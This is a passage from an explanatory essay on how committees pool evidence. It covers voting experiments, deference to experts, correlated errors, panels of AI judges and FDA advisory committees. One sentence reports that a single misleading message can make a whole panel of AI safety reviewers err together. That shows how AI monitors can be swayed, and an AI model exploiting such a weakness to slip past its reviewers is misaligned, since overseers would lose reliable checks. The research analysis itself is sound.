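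In this experiment, more than half of the uninformed students paid to vote when they could have abstained for free, even though the hints were free and reliable and everyone knew that three people had them. This counts against the idea that people guess mainly when information is weak or expensive. The group is right 97.2 per cent of the time if all three uninformed members abstain, 91.8 per cent if one of them guesses, and 85.9 per cent if all three guess.

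Hunches are not a convincing explanation for why uninformed members vote. When the other uninformed members abstain, a guess matters only if it sides with the minority in a 2 to 1 split, and the odds are then 9 to 1 that it is wrong. A person would need to be more than 90 per cent sure of a hunch to have reason to vote. It is more plausible that these members felt they ought to vote or did not think the problem through. The students in Sydney had one attempt, whereas those at Princeton had ten rounds under each set of conditions and cast fewer unhelpful votes over time.

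### Knowing what colleagues have learned

Members with some evidence can make the opposite mistake and abstain when the group needs their votes. In Bandyopadhyay, Deb and colleagues (2024), *The Swing Voter's Curse Revisited*, members chose between a signal that was right 90 per cent of the time and a cheaper one that was right 51, 60 or 80 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. In some versions, members learned nothing about their colleagues before voting. In others, they learned which signal each colleague had chosen, or both the choice and what the signal showed. In a further version, members decided what to reveal and could lie.

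Suppose one member of a group of three has a signal that is right 90 per cent of the time, and the other two have signals that are right 80 per cent of the time. The group is right 90 per cent of the time if the two weaker members abstain and 92.8 per cent of the time if all three vote, because two weak signals that agree are better evidence than the strong one. The dividing line is 75 per cent under the earlier test for adding two members to a panel, so two members with 60 per cent signals should abstain.

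Abstaining does the most harm when all members have made the same choice. If all three bought the 80 per cent signal and each abstains because they believe someone else knows more, the decision falls to a coin toss instead of a vote that would have been right 89.6 per cent of the time. Members who can see what their colleagues' signals show do not face this danger.

When members could not see what their colleagues' signals showed, many with weak signals abstained, and their groups did worse than groups whose members knew more. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues point out that the less informed groups could in theory have done as well if everyone had voted. Ambrus and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier experiment by Rebecca Morton and Jean-Robert Tyran. Less informed members sensibly abstained when the gap in knowledge was large, but many also abstained when it was small and the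 group would have done better if everyone had voted.

A chair who tells members to abstain when they feel unsure could therefore lose useful evidence, which is another reason to ask members for facts before they vote.

### Votes that outsiders can see

The economists Andrea Mattozzi and Marcos Nakaguma have modelled committees whose members care about their careers as well as the decision. In their model, making individual votes public can lead incompetent members to vote when they would otherwise have abstained.

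In a simple example, an uninformed member who cares only about reputation does better to guess than to abstain publicly. Outsiders believe that half of a committee's members are competent and always know the right answer, while the rest know nothing. If the incompetent members abstain, everyone can tell who they are. If they guess, they are right half the time. Competent members then cast two of every three right votes, so an outsider who sees a right vote puts the chance that the voter is competent at two thirds. A wrong vote reveals that a member is incompetent, but this is no worse for the member's reputation than abstaining.

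Secret votes remove this temptation, since outsiders see only the committee's decision and members look best when it is right. But secrecy also lets competent members who are biased towards one answer vote against what they know without risking looking incompetent. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues report Mattozzi and Nakaguma's finding that public voting leads to better decisions when members' biases are strong, and secret voting does otherwise.

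The example assumes that outsiders eventually learn the right answer. If they never do, as may happen with a safety board, a guess cannot count against the person who made it, so members are even more tempted to guess in public. But reputation cannot fully explain why uninformed members vote. The students in Sydney voted in secret, and even the experimenters could not link a vote to a person, yet more than half of those without a hint voted for an answer instead of abstaining.

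### Students, small stakes and professional boards

The 91 per cent abstention rate at Princeton is a poor guide to how often members of a professional board will abstain. The students knew that someone in their group might have proof, and learned after every round whether the group had been right. A drug committee has no member with proof and may wait years to learn whether its advice was good. Its members also choose how carefully to read the file, much as the students in Mexico City and Cologne chose whether to pay for a signal. If those conditions matter as much as the experiments suggest, uninformed board members will often vote unless someone gives them a good reason to abstain.

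Some students may have guessed because abstaining is dull and little money was at stake. A right decision earned each student about 75 extra cents at Princeton and 25 euro cents in Cologne. A board member who could help to put a dangerous drug on the market has far better reasons to be careful. But the students in Sydney had $10 at stake and guessed much more often than those at Princeton, so higher stakes alone may not stop uninformed members from guessing. Board members also have more to lose by looking ignorant, which could push them to vote rather than abstain.

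None of these experiments used members of real boards, so it is hard to say how professionals would differ from students. Years of practice might teach specialists to abstain on questions outside their field, or might make them trust hunches that have no basis in the case. In most of the experiments, people also had to vote without talking, so the results are a better guide to panels whose members work separately than to committees that debate.

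The experiments also made it much easier than it is in practice for people to tell whether they were uninformed. A student who drew a white ball, or received a sheet that read "No Hint", knew for certain that they were uninformed. A cardiologist who has read the summary of a cancer trial has to judge alone whether that is useful evidence and whether a colleague has better evidence.

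## Whether members can tell who is better informed

In experiments, people follow an expert too readily when someone has pointed the expert out to them. But pairs who work together tend to give each other's opinions equal weight even if one person is much better at the task, so the weaker partner relies too little on the stronger one.

### Delegating to known experts

In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026) told participants who the experts were, so nobody had to work it out. In their first experiment, 300 people, mostly students, played in groups of five with one expert or groups of fifteen with three. A computer hid a prize in one of two boxes and sent each player a hint. An expert's hint had a 70 per cent chance of being right. Each non-expert's hint had a chance between 50 and 70 per cent, and players knew the figure for their own hint. Non-experts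 could give their vote to an expert under one rule and abstain under another.

A few players should step back under either rule, namely those with the weakest hints. These are the theoretical predictions:

| | Five members, one expert | Fifteen members, three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Best share of non-experts to delegate | 22% | 16% |
| Accuracy at that share | 73.1% | 84.3% |
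| Best share of non-experts to abstain | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy at that share | 72.4% | 84.9% |

Players abstained at about the best rate, but they delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have, even in the last ten rounds. Some players' hints were right at least 65 per cent of the time, nearly as often as an expert's. In groups of five, these players still delegated in 37 per cent of cases but abstained in only 9 per cent.

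The voting rules usually led to the same decision, so their effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Mooers and colleagues therefore used their data to simulate the experiment 100,000 times, and compared the rules only where they led to different decisions. Voting by all was right more often than delegation in 70 per cent of the simulated experiments with groups of five and 67 per cent of those with groups of fifteen. It was right more often than abstention in only 44 and 31 per cent, respectively. This is modest evidence against delegation, since the simulations add no information beyond what the 300 players provided. In one of the two versions of the experiment, delegation in groups of five did almost as well as voting by all.

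In the second experiment, which gave participants no probabilities, 550 people watched 300 dots on a screen for one second and judged whether the few that moved together were going left or right. The experts were the 20 per cent of each group with the best recent scores. In groups of five, people delegated more than twice as often as they abstained. In the simulations, having everyone vote beat delegation in 87 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on group size, and did about as well as abstention or slightly better.

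Afterwards, the participants estimated how often they and the experts had been right. In the groups of five and fifteen, they put their own accuracy at 58 per cent on average, which was almost exactly correct. They overrated the people whom the experimenters had labelled as experts, putting their accuracy at 71 per cent when it was 63. This overestimate cannot fully explain the high rate of delegation, because people with similar beliefs still delegated more than they abstained.

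Mooers and colleagues suspect that someone who considers delegating compares their own hint with the expert's and forgets that others may delegate too. If only those two people mattered, following the expert would always be right. Someone who considers abstaining is more likely to ask who will still be voting.

### Why abstention loses less information

Delegated votes can leave other well-informed people without a say, as in the earlier panel of three judges and two coin-tossers, whereas an abstention leaves everyone who still votes with one vote each. Suppose a group of five has one expert with a competence of 0.7, two members at 0.65 and two at 0.55. The group's accuracy depends on what the weakest two do:

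| Weakest members who step back | If they delegate to the expert | If they abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| One | 73.1% | 70.2% |
| Both | 70.0% | 74.1% |

One delegated vote helps, because the expert then has two votes and the other three members can still outvote the expert by voting together. A second delegated vote gives the expert three of the five votes, so nobody else's evidence can affect the result. If the two members who delegated abstain instead, the two members at 0.65 can outvote the expert together. A single abstention does badly only because it leaves an even number of voters, who may tie.

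The same thing happens in a group of fifteen in which three experts are each right with probability 0.7, six members with probability 0.65 and six with probability 0.55. If the weakest six abstain, the group is right 85.5 per cent of the time. If they instead give their votes to the experts, two to each, it is right 83.4 per cent of the time.

*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) describes an earlier proof that, under a class of delegation rules, votes will sometimes become concentrated on too few people. Some evidence suggests that people who know each other can avoid this. Mooers and colleagues describe an experiment by Adam Berinsky and others in which acquaintances answered general knowledge questions and could choose a delegate. The results were encouraging both on whether votes went to more competent people and on whether they became too concentrated. But the experiment was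 small, and delegation did not significantly increase the share of right answers.

### One expert opinion that everyone hears

An expert with no vote can decide the outcome if every member hears the expert's opinion and follows it. Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, tested this in Edinburgh with committees of seven and fifteen. Each member had a private signal that was right 65 per cent of the time. In some committees, all members also saw a public signal, representing an expert's opinion, that was right 70 per cent of the time. Members could not talk or abstain.

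A member whose own signal contradicts the expert has good reason to think the expert is right. The chance is 56 per cent (0.7 × 0.35, against 0.3 × 0.65). But if all seven members reason this way, the committee just repeats the expert's opinion and is right 70 per cent of the time, although a majority of their private signals would be right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose that some members always follow the expert and the rest follow their own signals:

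| Members of seven who follow the expert | Committee's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 81.2% |
| 2 | 79.1% |
| 3 | 74.3% |
| 4 or more | 70.0% |

The expert's opinion is only slightly more informative than one member's signal, so it helps if one member adopts it but does harm if several do. If the opinion and the members' signals were weighted optimally, the opinion would overturn a 4 to 3 majority but no larger one, and the committee would be right 82.1 per cent of the time.

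Members gave the expert's signal far more weight than they should have. When it disagreed with their own signal, they should have followed their own at least 94 per cent of the time, but they did so only 35 per cent of the time in committees of seven and 31 per cent in committees of fifteen. Their behaviour changed very little over sixty rounds. Committees of seven sided with the expert in 98 per cent of their decisions, and committees of fifteen did so in all of them.

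In the larger committees, accuracy was 70.0 per cent with the expert and 82.8 per cent without it, a difference too large to be chance. The smaller committees were right 73.9 per cent of the time with the expert and 70.0 per cent without it, a difference that could be chance. Even without an expert, members of the smaller committees voted against their own signals 15 per cent of the time, so they wasted much of their private evidence.

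Two variations help explain why members followed the expert. In one, the public signal was right only 60 per cent of the time, which made it weaker than members' own signals. Members followed their own signals in 82 per cent of disagreements, so they were not simply following whatever everyone could see. In the other, the experimenters gave information as strong as the expert's opinion but less prominently, by explaining once at the start that the prize would be in the blue box 70 per cent of the time. Members then followed their own signals in 60 per cent of disagreements, about twice as often as when the expert's opinion was on the screen.

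Many members also underestimated how accurate a majority vote could be. Kawamura and Vlaseros let 135 of them choose whether a computer would vote according to all fifteen private signals, which would be right 89 per cent of the time, or follow the public signal. About six in ten chose the public signal.

Kawamura and Vlaseros (2015), in an earlier version of *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, suggest showing the expert's opinion to only a few members, or agreeing beforehand who will follow it. In the committee of seven, only one member should see or follow it. They tested neither remedy, and a drug committee could hardly hide the FDA's analysis from most of its members. It could more easily ask members to write down their own view of the data before they learn an expert's conclusion.

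There is evidence from medicine that a group of non-specialists can know more than a specialist. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined the possible diagnoses that doctors and medical students had listed independently for online cases. Groups of non-specialists were significantly more accurate than individual specialists, even on cases in the specialists' own fields. A committee that adopted the specialist's answer would have lost that advantage.

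### Advisers with unequal audiences

On many committees, busy members take advice from a colleague who has read the papers. Buechel and Mechtenberg (2016), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks*, studied what happens when some advisers have more listeners than others. In their first study, 189 people in Hamburg played in groups of nine. Five were experts, who each had a signal that was right 60 per cent of the time, and the other four had no signal. Before the vote, some experts could send a recommendation to the members linked to them. Anyone could abstain.

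If the four uninformed members abstain, the majority of experts is right 68.3 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the group would be right if they all followed their adviser instead, and what those who received a recommendation really did:

| Who gives advice | Accuracy if all follow | Followed the advice | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four experts, to one member each | 68.3% | 80% | 13% |
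| Two experts, to two members each | 67.1% | 73% | 22% |
| One expert, to all four members | 60.0% | 52% | 36% |

In the last case, the adviser and four followers have five of the nine votes. One follower's vote can change the result only if the other four experts have all voted against the advice. The advice is then wrong 77 per cent of the time, so a member who thought this through would not follow it. This is the swing voter's curse again, except that the member should now abstain despite having some evidence.

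Many people seem to have understood part of this, since they followed an adviser less often when that adviser had a larger audience. Some advisers also held back. An expert who advised everyone sent no recommendation 35 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent when four experts each advised one member. But these adjustments were too small, and groups with a single adviser still did worse. Given all the signals in the group, their decisions had a 61 per cent chance of being right, compared with an average of 64 per cent in the other groups, including those with no advice.

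The loss was clearer in a second study with 160 people, where three experts had signals that were right 80 per cent of the time. The computer added four biased advisers, two for each answer, and members could not tell whether their own adviser was biased. Groups had a 73 per cent chance of deciding correctly when one adviser advised the whole audience, and a 79 per cent chance on average otherwise. Groups with a single adviser did significantly worse than groups that received no advice, even though members could ignore the advice.

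### Treating unequal colleagues as equals

In all these experiments, the researchers told participants whose evidence was better. Members of a real board often have to work this out for themselves, and when they do, they tend to give too little weight to the differences between them.

*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* reviews experiments in which two people each judged a faint image and then discussed it if they disagreed. Pairs did better than their better member alone when both people were about equally good at the task, but not when one was much worse.

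Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, found a likely reason. Pairs in Denmark, Iran and China gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight regardless of how much their competence differed, even when the researchers gave them explicit feedback on the gap or paid them for correct joint decisions. According to *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making*, which used the same kind of task, the better member tends to give the worse one's opinion too much weight, while the worse member gives the better one's too little.

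This result appeared in three countries, so it is probably not specific to one culture. But two strangers looking at faint images have little else by which to judge each other, whereas board members know each other's training and may have worked together for years. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review, suggests that people treat each other as equals to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a hard decision. Those motives could be at least as strong on a board.

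Pooling judgements can have the same weakness even when nobody talks. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, combined diagnoses that doctors had made separately. The group tended to do better than its best doctor when the doctors were about equally accurate, but did worse when their accuracy varied more. The researchers concluded that hospitals should group doctors of similar accuracy, for instance when two doctors read the same mammogram.

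That advice requires a record of each doctor's accuracy. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern with lower-back X-rays, and reports that pooling is still the better choice when no such record exists. A pooled verdict is more accurate than the average reader's, and in that case a hospital cannot tell which reader is best.

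Teams of AI language models also compromise with members who know less. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of their best member even when the researchers told them which model was the expert, and larger teams did worse. Naming the expert might therefore not be enough when AI graders discuss their verdicts, and the panel may need a rule for weighting each verdict.

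### When confidence is a usable guide

Members who do not know each other's records may go by how sure each person sounds. Confidence works well for choosing between one person's own answers. Hasan and Trueblood (2022), in *The Wisdom of the Confident Crowd in Medical Image Decision-making*, had students and medical professionals judge twice whether the cells in an image were cancerous. Using each person's more confident answer improved accuracy for both groups.

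Confidence is a worse guide to which of two people is right, because someone with poor judgement can feel just as sure as someone with good judgement. The review of the experiments with faint images argues that people's stated confidence reflects how strong the evidence looks relative to their own usual error. A listener who hears "fairly sure" therefore cannot tell whether the speaker has good eyesight and saw a faint image or has poor eyesight and saw a clear one.

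Suppose that A is right 84 per cent of the time and B 62 per cent, that each reports confidence in this way, and that their errors are independent and normally distributed. If they follow the more confident person when they disagree, they will be right 82 per cent of the time, which is worse than A alone. The best weighting would make them right 85 per cent of the time. If B were as good as A, following the more confident person would make them right 92 per cent of the time. With A at 84 per cent, this rule does better than A alone only if B is right more than about 66 per cent of the time.

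Kurvers and colleagues found much the same with doctors. Using the diagnosis of the most confident doctor in each group gave results similar to those of a majority vote. When the doctors differed a lot in accuracy, the best one still did better than the group, so confidence did not reliably identify that doctor.

Members' stated confidence would be a good guide to who is better informed if it meant the same thing for everyone, so that anyone who claimed to be 80 per cent sure was right eight times in ten. It could then replace competence in the formula for optimal weights. An organisation can check whether its graders' confidence matches their accuracy if it has an answer key for some of the items, but a safety board rarely has one. Discussion may also hide differences between members, since people in small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence.

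### How labels may explain both errors

The two errors are compatible if people react more strongly to a label than to a difference they have to notice for themselves. A label such as "expert", or a figure of 70 per cent on a screen, prompts each member to compare themselves with one better informed person and follow that person. Without such a cue, members have to keep track of who has been right, and treating everyone as equal is easier and more polite. Kawamura and Vlaseros's results support this explanation, because members relied much less on the expert's information when it was less prominent, although it was just as accurate.

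But Mahmoodi and colleagues' pairs kept treating each other as equals even after explicit feedback about the gap in their competence, so people do not always defer when they learn who is more competent. The experiments also differed in more than labels. In a committee of fifteen, each member can have a good reason to follow the expert, but the group's judgement suffers when everyone does so at once. This cannot happen in the same way when two people settle a disagreement. None of these experiments varied only whether the better informed person was labelled, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

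If it is right, a board could defer too much to a recognised expert and too little to an unrecognised one in the same meeting. When a virologist on a safety board calls a laboratory protocol harmless, the others may drop their doubts, including well-founded ones. When the board then discusses whether the testers got the model to show everything it could do, no member's title marks them as the expert, and the virologist's guess may count for as much as the opinion of a colleague who has run such tests for years.

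## Whether members' errors are independent

Members who defer to the same expert repeat that expert's mistakes. Uninformed members can also share mistakes if they all make the same obvious guess, which harms the group's judgement far more than guessing separately would.

### When uninformed members guess alike

Take the three members with a competence of 0.8, whose majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. Some newcomers join who know nothing themselves. They either toss a coin each or all follow one report that is right half the time:

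| Newcomers | Each tosses a coin | All follow one report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.4% | 75.2% |
| 4 | 77.5% | 50.0% |

Every newcomer is right half the time in both columns. Four followers always outvote the other three members, so the panel is right only when the report is. With two followers, the panel is right 99.2 per cent of the time when the report is right, because only one of the three informed members needs to be right. When the report is wrong, all three must be right, which happens 51.2 per cent of the time. Since the report is right half the time, the panel is right 75.2 per cent of the time overall.

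Followers can help if their report is accurate enough. Two newcomers who judge separately improve this panel if each is right more than two thirds of the time. But two followers supply only one judgement between them, so their report must be right more than 80 per cent of the time to justify overturning a 2 to 1 majority.

Learning what others think can make a shared error worse. *The Dark Side of the Vote*, MS2Discovery's summary of a laboratory experiment, reports that telling voters which option was popular helped groups when a minority of voters were biased but harmed them when a majority were.

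### The effective number of votes

Most shared errors fall somewhere between separate coins and a single report. The usual measure is the correlation of two members' errors, r, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both members are wrong in exactly the same cases. If each is wrong with probability e, then

r = (probability that both are wrong − e²) ÷ (e × (1 − e))

If two members are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and both are wrong in 12 per cent of cases, the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.5.

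The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the correlated votes actually cast. For n members with an average correlation of r, the standard formula is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of the share of wrong votes across cases. With n independent votes, this variance is e(1 − e)/n. Correlation between members multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the share varies as much as it would with fewer independent votes. Survey statisticians make the same adjustment when they question several people from one household or village. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, applied the idea to expert advice.

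As n grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. If r is 0.2, the limit is 5 effective votes. Five members have 2.8, thirteen have 3.8 and a hundred have 4.8. The limit exists because adding members averages out their individual mistakes but not the ones they share.

The formula leaves out competence. If four coin-tossers join three good judges and all errors are independent, the effective number rises from 3 to 7, but accuracy falls to 77.5 per cent.

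It also leaves out how the errors are grouped. Braha and de Aguiar cite work by Serguei Kaniovski showing that members' competence and the correlation between each pair do not determine how often a majority is right. Suppose three members are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and each pair is wrong together 8 per cent of the time. The correlation is 0.25 and the effective number is 2, but the errors could follow either of these patterns:

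| | All three right | Exactly one wrong | Exactly two wrong | All three wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors come in threes | 56% | 36% | 0% | 8% | 92% |
| Errors come in twos | 64% | 12% | 24% | 0% | 76% |

A three-member panel that decides by majority is wrong whenever two members are wrong, so a third mistake in the same case makes no difference to the verdict. The panel in the first row does better than three independent members would, despite its lower effective number.

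### Nine AI judges

Developers often use a panel of AI models to grade other models' output, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In two tasks, the models read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In another, they chose between two possible explanations for a situation. Each task had 1,000 items that a hundred people had already labelled, and Kohli treated the most common human label as the right answer.

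| | Sentence pairs, first set | Sentence pairs, second set | Choice of hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy of a simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

On the first set, five judges had 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four added almost nothing. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. Kohli calculates that if the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02 per cent of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

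To simulate an independent panel, Kohli sorted the items into three equal groups by how much the hundred people had disagreed. For each judge and group, Kohli tabulated how often the judge gave each answer when a particular answer was right. For every item, the computer drew nine votes separately from these tables and took the most common answer, repeating this 10,000 times. Even independent judges tend to be wrong on the same hard items, and using separate tables for each group allows for this.

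This allowance explained only 6.8 per cent of the gap of 22 percentage points on the first set, but three groups measure difficulty only crudely. Suppose nine judges are all right on 70 yes-or-no items and all wrong on another 30 that contain a trap. A simulation that gave each judge an independent 30 per cent chance of error on every item would predict 90 per cent accuracy. If only language models fall for the trap, a more varied panel might come close to that figure, but if everyone does, no panel could. With ten groups, difficulty explained 13.5 per cent of the gap on the first set and up to about a third on the others. Shared errors therefore probably reduce the panel's accuracy by less than the simulated gap, though still by a large amount.

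### Why better weighting recovered little

Kohli also tried weighting the panel's votes to improve its accuracy, on these tasks and on a fourth in which the judges picked the better of two AI answers. The best result from a stable method came from Dawid-Skene, which raised accuracy on the choice of hypothesis from 88.7 to 89.5 per cent, closing 10.5 per cent of the gap. On the first set of sentence pairs, the same method lowered accuracy from 72.0 to 70.7 per cent, probably because it overrated judges who shared errors.

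Weighting judges by their measured accuracy barely changed the results. On the first set, their accuracy ranged only from 64 to 72 per cent, so all nine votes counted almost equally. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, so no weighting could have produced the right answer on those.

Another method gave less weight to judges whose errors tended to coincide. It closed 21 per cent of the gap on the fourth task but did worse than a simple majority on the choice of hypothesis. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* describes a similar problem in forecasting, where errors in the estimates of skill and correlation can make the combined forecast worse than one produced by a simpler method.

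Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the shared errors is too strong. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it would have closed 46 per cent of the gap on the second set of sentence pairs. An organisation would need an answer key for some items to identify that judge, but it would also need one to weight judges by accuracy.

### The human comparison

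By the same formula, people had 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes on the three tasks, about twice as many as the AI judges. Kohli obtained these figures by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the hundred that people had given, so they describe a new group of ten strangers for each item. A fixed panel of ten colleagues with the same training might share more of their mistakes.

The comparison also favours people because the answer counted as right is the one most people gave. If 60 of the hundred people misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake counts as the right answer, and an AI judge that reads the sentence correctly counts as wrong. The human figures are therefore weak evidence that a panel of people would be more independent than a panel of models.

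Some of the AI judges' errors may also be reasonable minority readings. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the group on which people disagreed most. But this cannot explain the whole result, because the judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. They had 1.99 on the fourth task, which had a fixed answer key instead of a hundred human labels.

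Rewording the instructions barely changed the effective number, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Using models from different companies did not help much either. The average correlation was 0.39 for pairs from different companies and 0.44 for pairs from the same company, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### More accurate judges can share more errors

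Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, on 400 pairs of AI answers. Each model picked the better answer 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. On a larger set of pairs, the errors of ten judges built from five smaller models had a correlation of only 0.21, which made their ten votes equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

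A few mistakes in the answer key could account for much of the high correlation. Suppose judges make independent errors on 5 per cent of items and the key is wrong for 4 per cent. Where the key is wrong, nearly all the judges will appear to make the same mistake. Their measured accuracy will be about 91 per cent and the correlation of their errors 0.40, even though their real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to a tenth of the reference answers at random hardly changed the correlation for the smaller models. This is weak evidence about the stronger models, because a faulty key matters more when judges make few errors of their own.

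The results also show why an organisation should not choose a panel by its number of effective votes alone. A mixed panel of six strong and five weaker models had 3.8 effective votes and was right on 91.5 per cent of the 400 pairs. The three newer models had far fewer effective votes but were right on 93.3 per cent.

The effective number is more useful as a warning against counting every vote as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs from one category and tested whether the ten judges significantly preferred the better answers. They found a significant preference in 79 per cent of the samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52 per cent when they treated each pair as a single observation.

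### Why people make the same mistakes

People can make the same mistakes without speaking to one another. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested a method of making software safer by running several versions of a program and following the majority. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions from the same specification. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for software engineers, reports that each version went through a million tests and that many failed in the same way on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent errors at the 99 per cent confidence level. A likely reason is that some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

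Shared briefings are another cause of correlated errors. Hu and Qu (2026) found in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* that one misleading message can make a whole panel of AI reviewers err together. Kawamura and Vlaseros compare briefing papers to the public signal in their experiment. Every committee of fifteen followed that signal, whether it was right or wrong.

Hard cases and misleading briefings can produce the same correlation but call for different remedies. In this example, members have an overall competence of 0.8 in every row:

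| | Correlation of errors | 3 members | 13 members | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 89.6% | 99.3% | nearly 100% |
| Members are right 95% of the time on easy cases and 65% on hard ones, which are equally common | 0.14 | 85.6% | 93.5% | nearly 100% |
| Members are right 85% of the time with a sound briefing and 35% with a misleading one, which they get in one case in ten | 0.14 | 87.4% | 91.2% | about 90% |

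The formula gives thirteen members 4.8 effective votes in both of the last two rows. More members would help with the hard cases, where each member is still right more often than not, but not with the misleading briefings, where most members are wrong. An organisation would do better to check the briefing or get a second analysis from someone who has not read it. Secret or simultaneous voting would not correct a misleading briefing, though it might stop members of a drug committee from copying one another's votes.

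Training also makes experts' opinions alike, since they learn the same methods and often consult the same data. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled each expert's opinion as a weighted average of several pieces of evidence plus some random error. The correlation between experts' opinions depended especially on the correlation between the pieces of evidence. Suppose two reviewers rate cancer drugs by survival and tumour shrinkage, which have a correlation of 0.5 and vary equally. One reviewer gives survival twice as much weight as shrinkage, and the other does the reverse. If neither makes random errors, their ratings will have a correlation of 0.93. If one used only survival and the other only shrinkage, the correlation would be 0.5. A board that wants independent opinions may therefore gain more from giving its members different evidence than from choosing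 members with different priorities.

In the same model, random error makes experts less alike. A low correlation between members of a real board could therefore mean that they have separate evidence or that some of them are guessing.

Broomell and Budescu cite studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts' judgements in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Using these figures in the formula for effective votes would be a mistake, because they measure the correlation between the experts' answers and the formula requires the correlation between their errors. Two forecasters who were nearly always right would give nearly identical answers even if their few errors were independent.

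Human errors can be independent enough for a panel to beat its best member. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* found that combining radiologists' separate readings of mammograms was more accurate than relying on the best radiologist. It suggests that the radiologists' errors were not perfectly correlated and that different radiologists were good at reading different kinds of case.

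Readers who work together may lose some of this advantage. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* summarises a study of 100 chest X-rays in which one radiologist detected 33 per cent of the lung cancers. Two who read together did little better, at 37 per cent, while two who read separately detected 46 per cent. Separate reading also raised the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged from 8 to 13 per cent, so part of the gain came from a greater readiness to report cancer.

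## Drug advisory committees: what changed when members voted at the same time

Members of an FDA advisory committee hear the same presentations and spend hours together before they vote, unlike radiologists, who can read an X-ray in separate rooms. Until 2007, committee members also voted in turn and heard the votes cast before theirs. The agency then told all its committees to vote at the same time. Because the FDA publishes transcripts of the meetings, this is the best documented case of a change in how real expert panels decide.

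### A day in committee

Most FDA advisory committee meetings last about eight hours, according to Zuckerman (2025) in *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*. Zuckerman runs a health research think tank and has taken part in hundreds of meetings. The company typically presents its evidence for about two hours, and FDA scientists present theirs for one or two. Patients and other members of the public can speak for an hour, which leaves about three hours for the committee to ask questions, discuss and vote. About a dozen medical experts attend, most of them practising doctors, with at least one patient or consumer representative. Weeks earlier, they receive the company's account of its evidence, often over 100 pages long, and the FDA's critique of it.

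Before August 2007, members of FDA drug advisory committees voted one at a time. Each gave a name and a vote, often with a reason, so the last to vote knew what everyone else had said. Members now vote at the same time by pressing buttons, although some committees raised their hands in the first years. Each member states and explains their vote only after the chair has announced the count. The FDA said it worried that under the old method early votes could build momentum and sway later voters, perhaps without their noticing.

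### Fewer unanimous votes, broader discussions

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, published in *Management Science*, examined committee votes on 1,091 questions at 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. About 45 per cent of votes were unanimous under the old rule and 26 per cent under the new one. The products, questions and membership also changed over those years. After adjusting for these changes, the researchers estimate that the new rule lowered the share of unanimous votes from 44.5 to 32.1 per cent, about two thirds of the raw drop.

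Even 26 per cent is a high rate of unanimity. Thirteen members who were each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would all agree only 5.5 per cent of the time. Some cases are presumably easy, and all the members have read the same papers, so a unanimous vote is still much weaker evidence than thirteen independent judgements.

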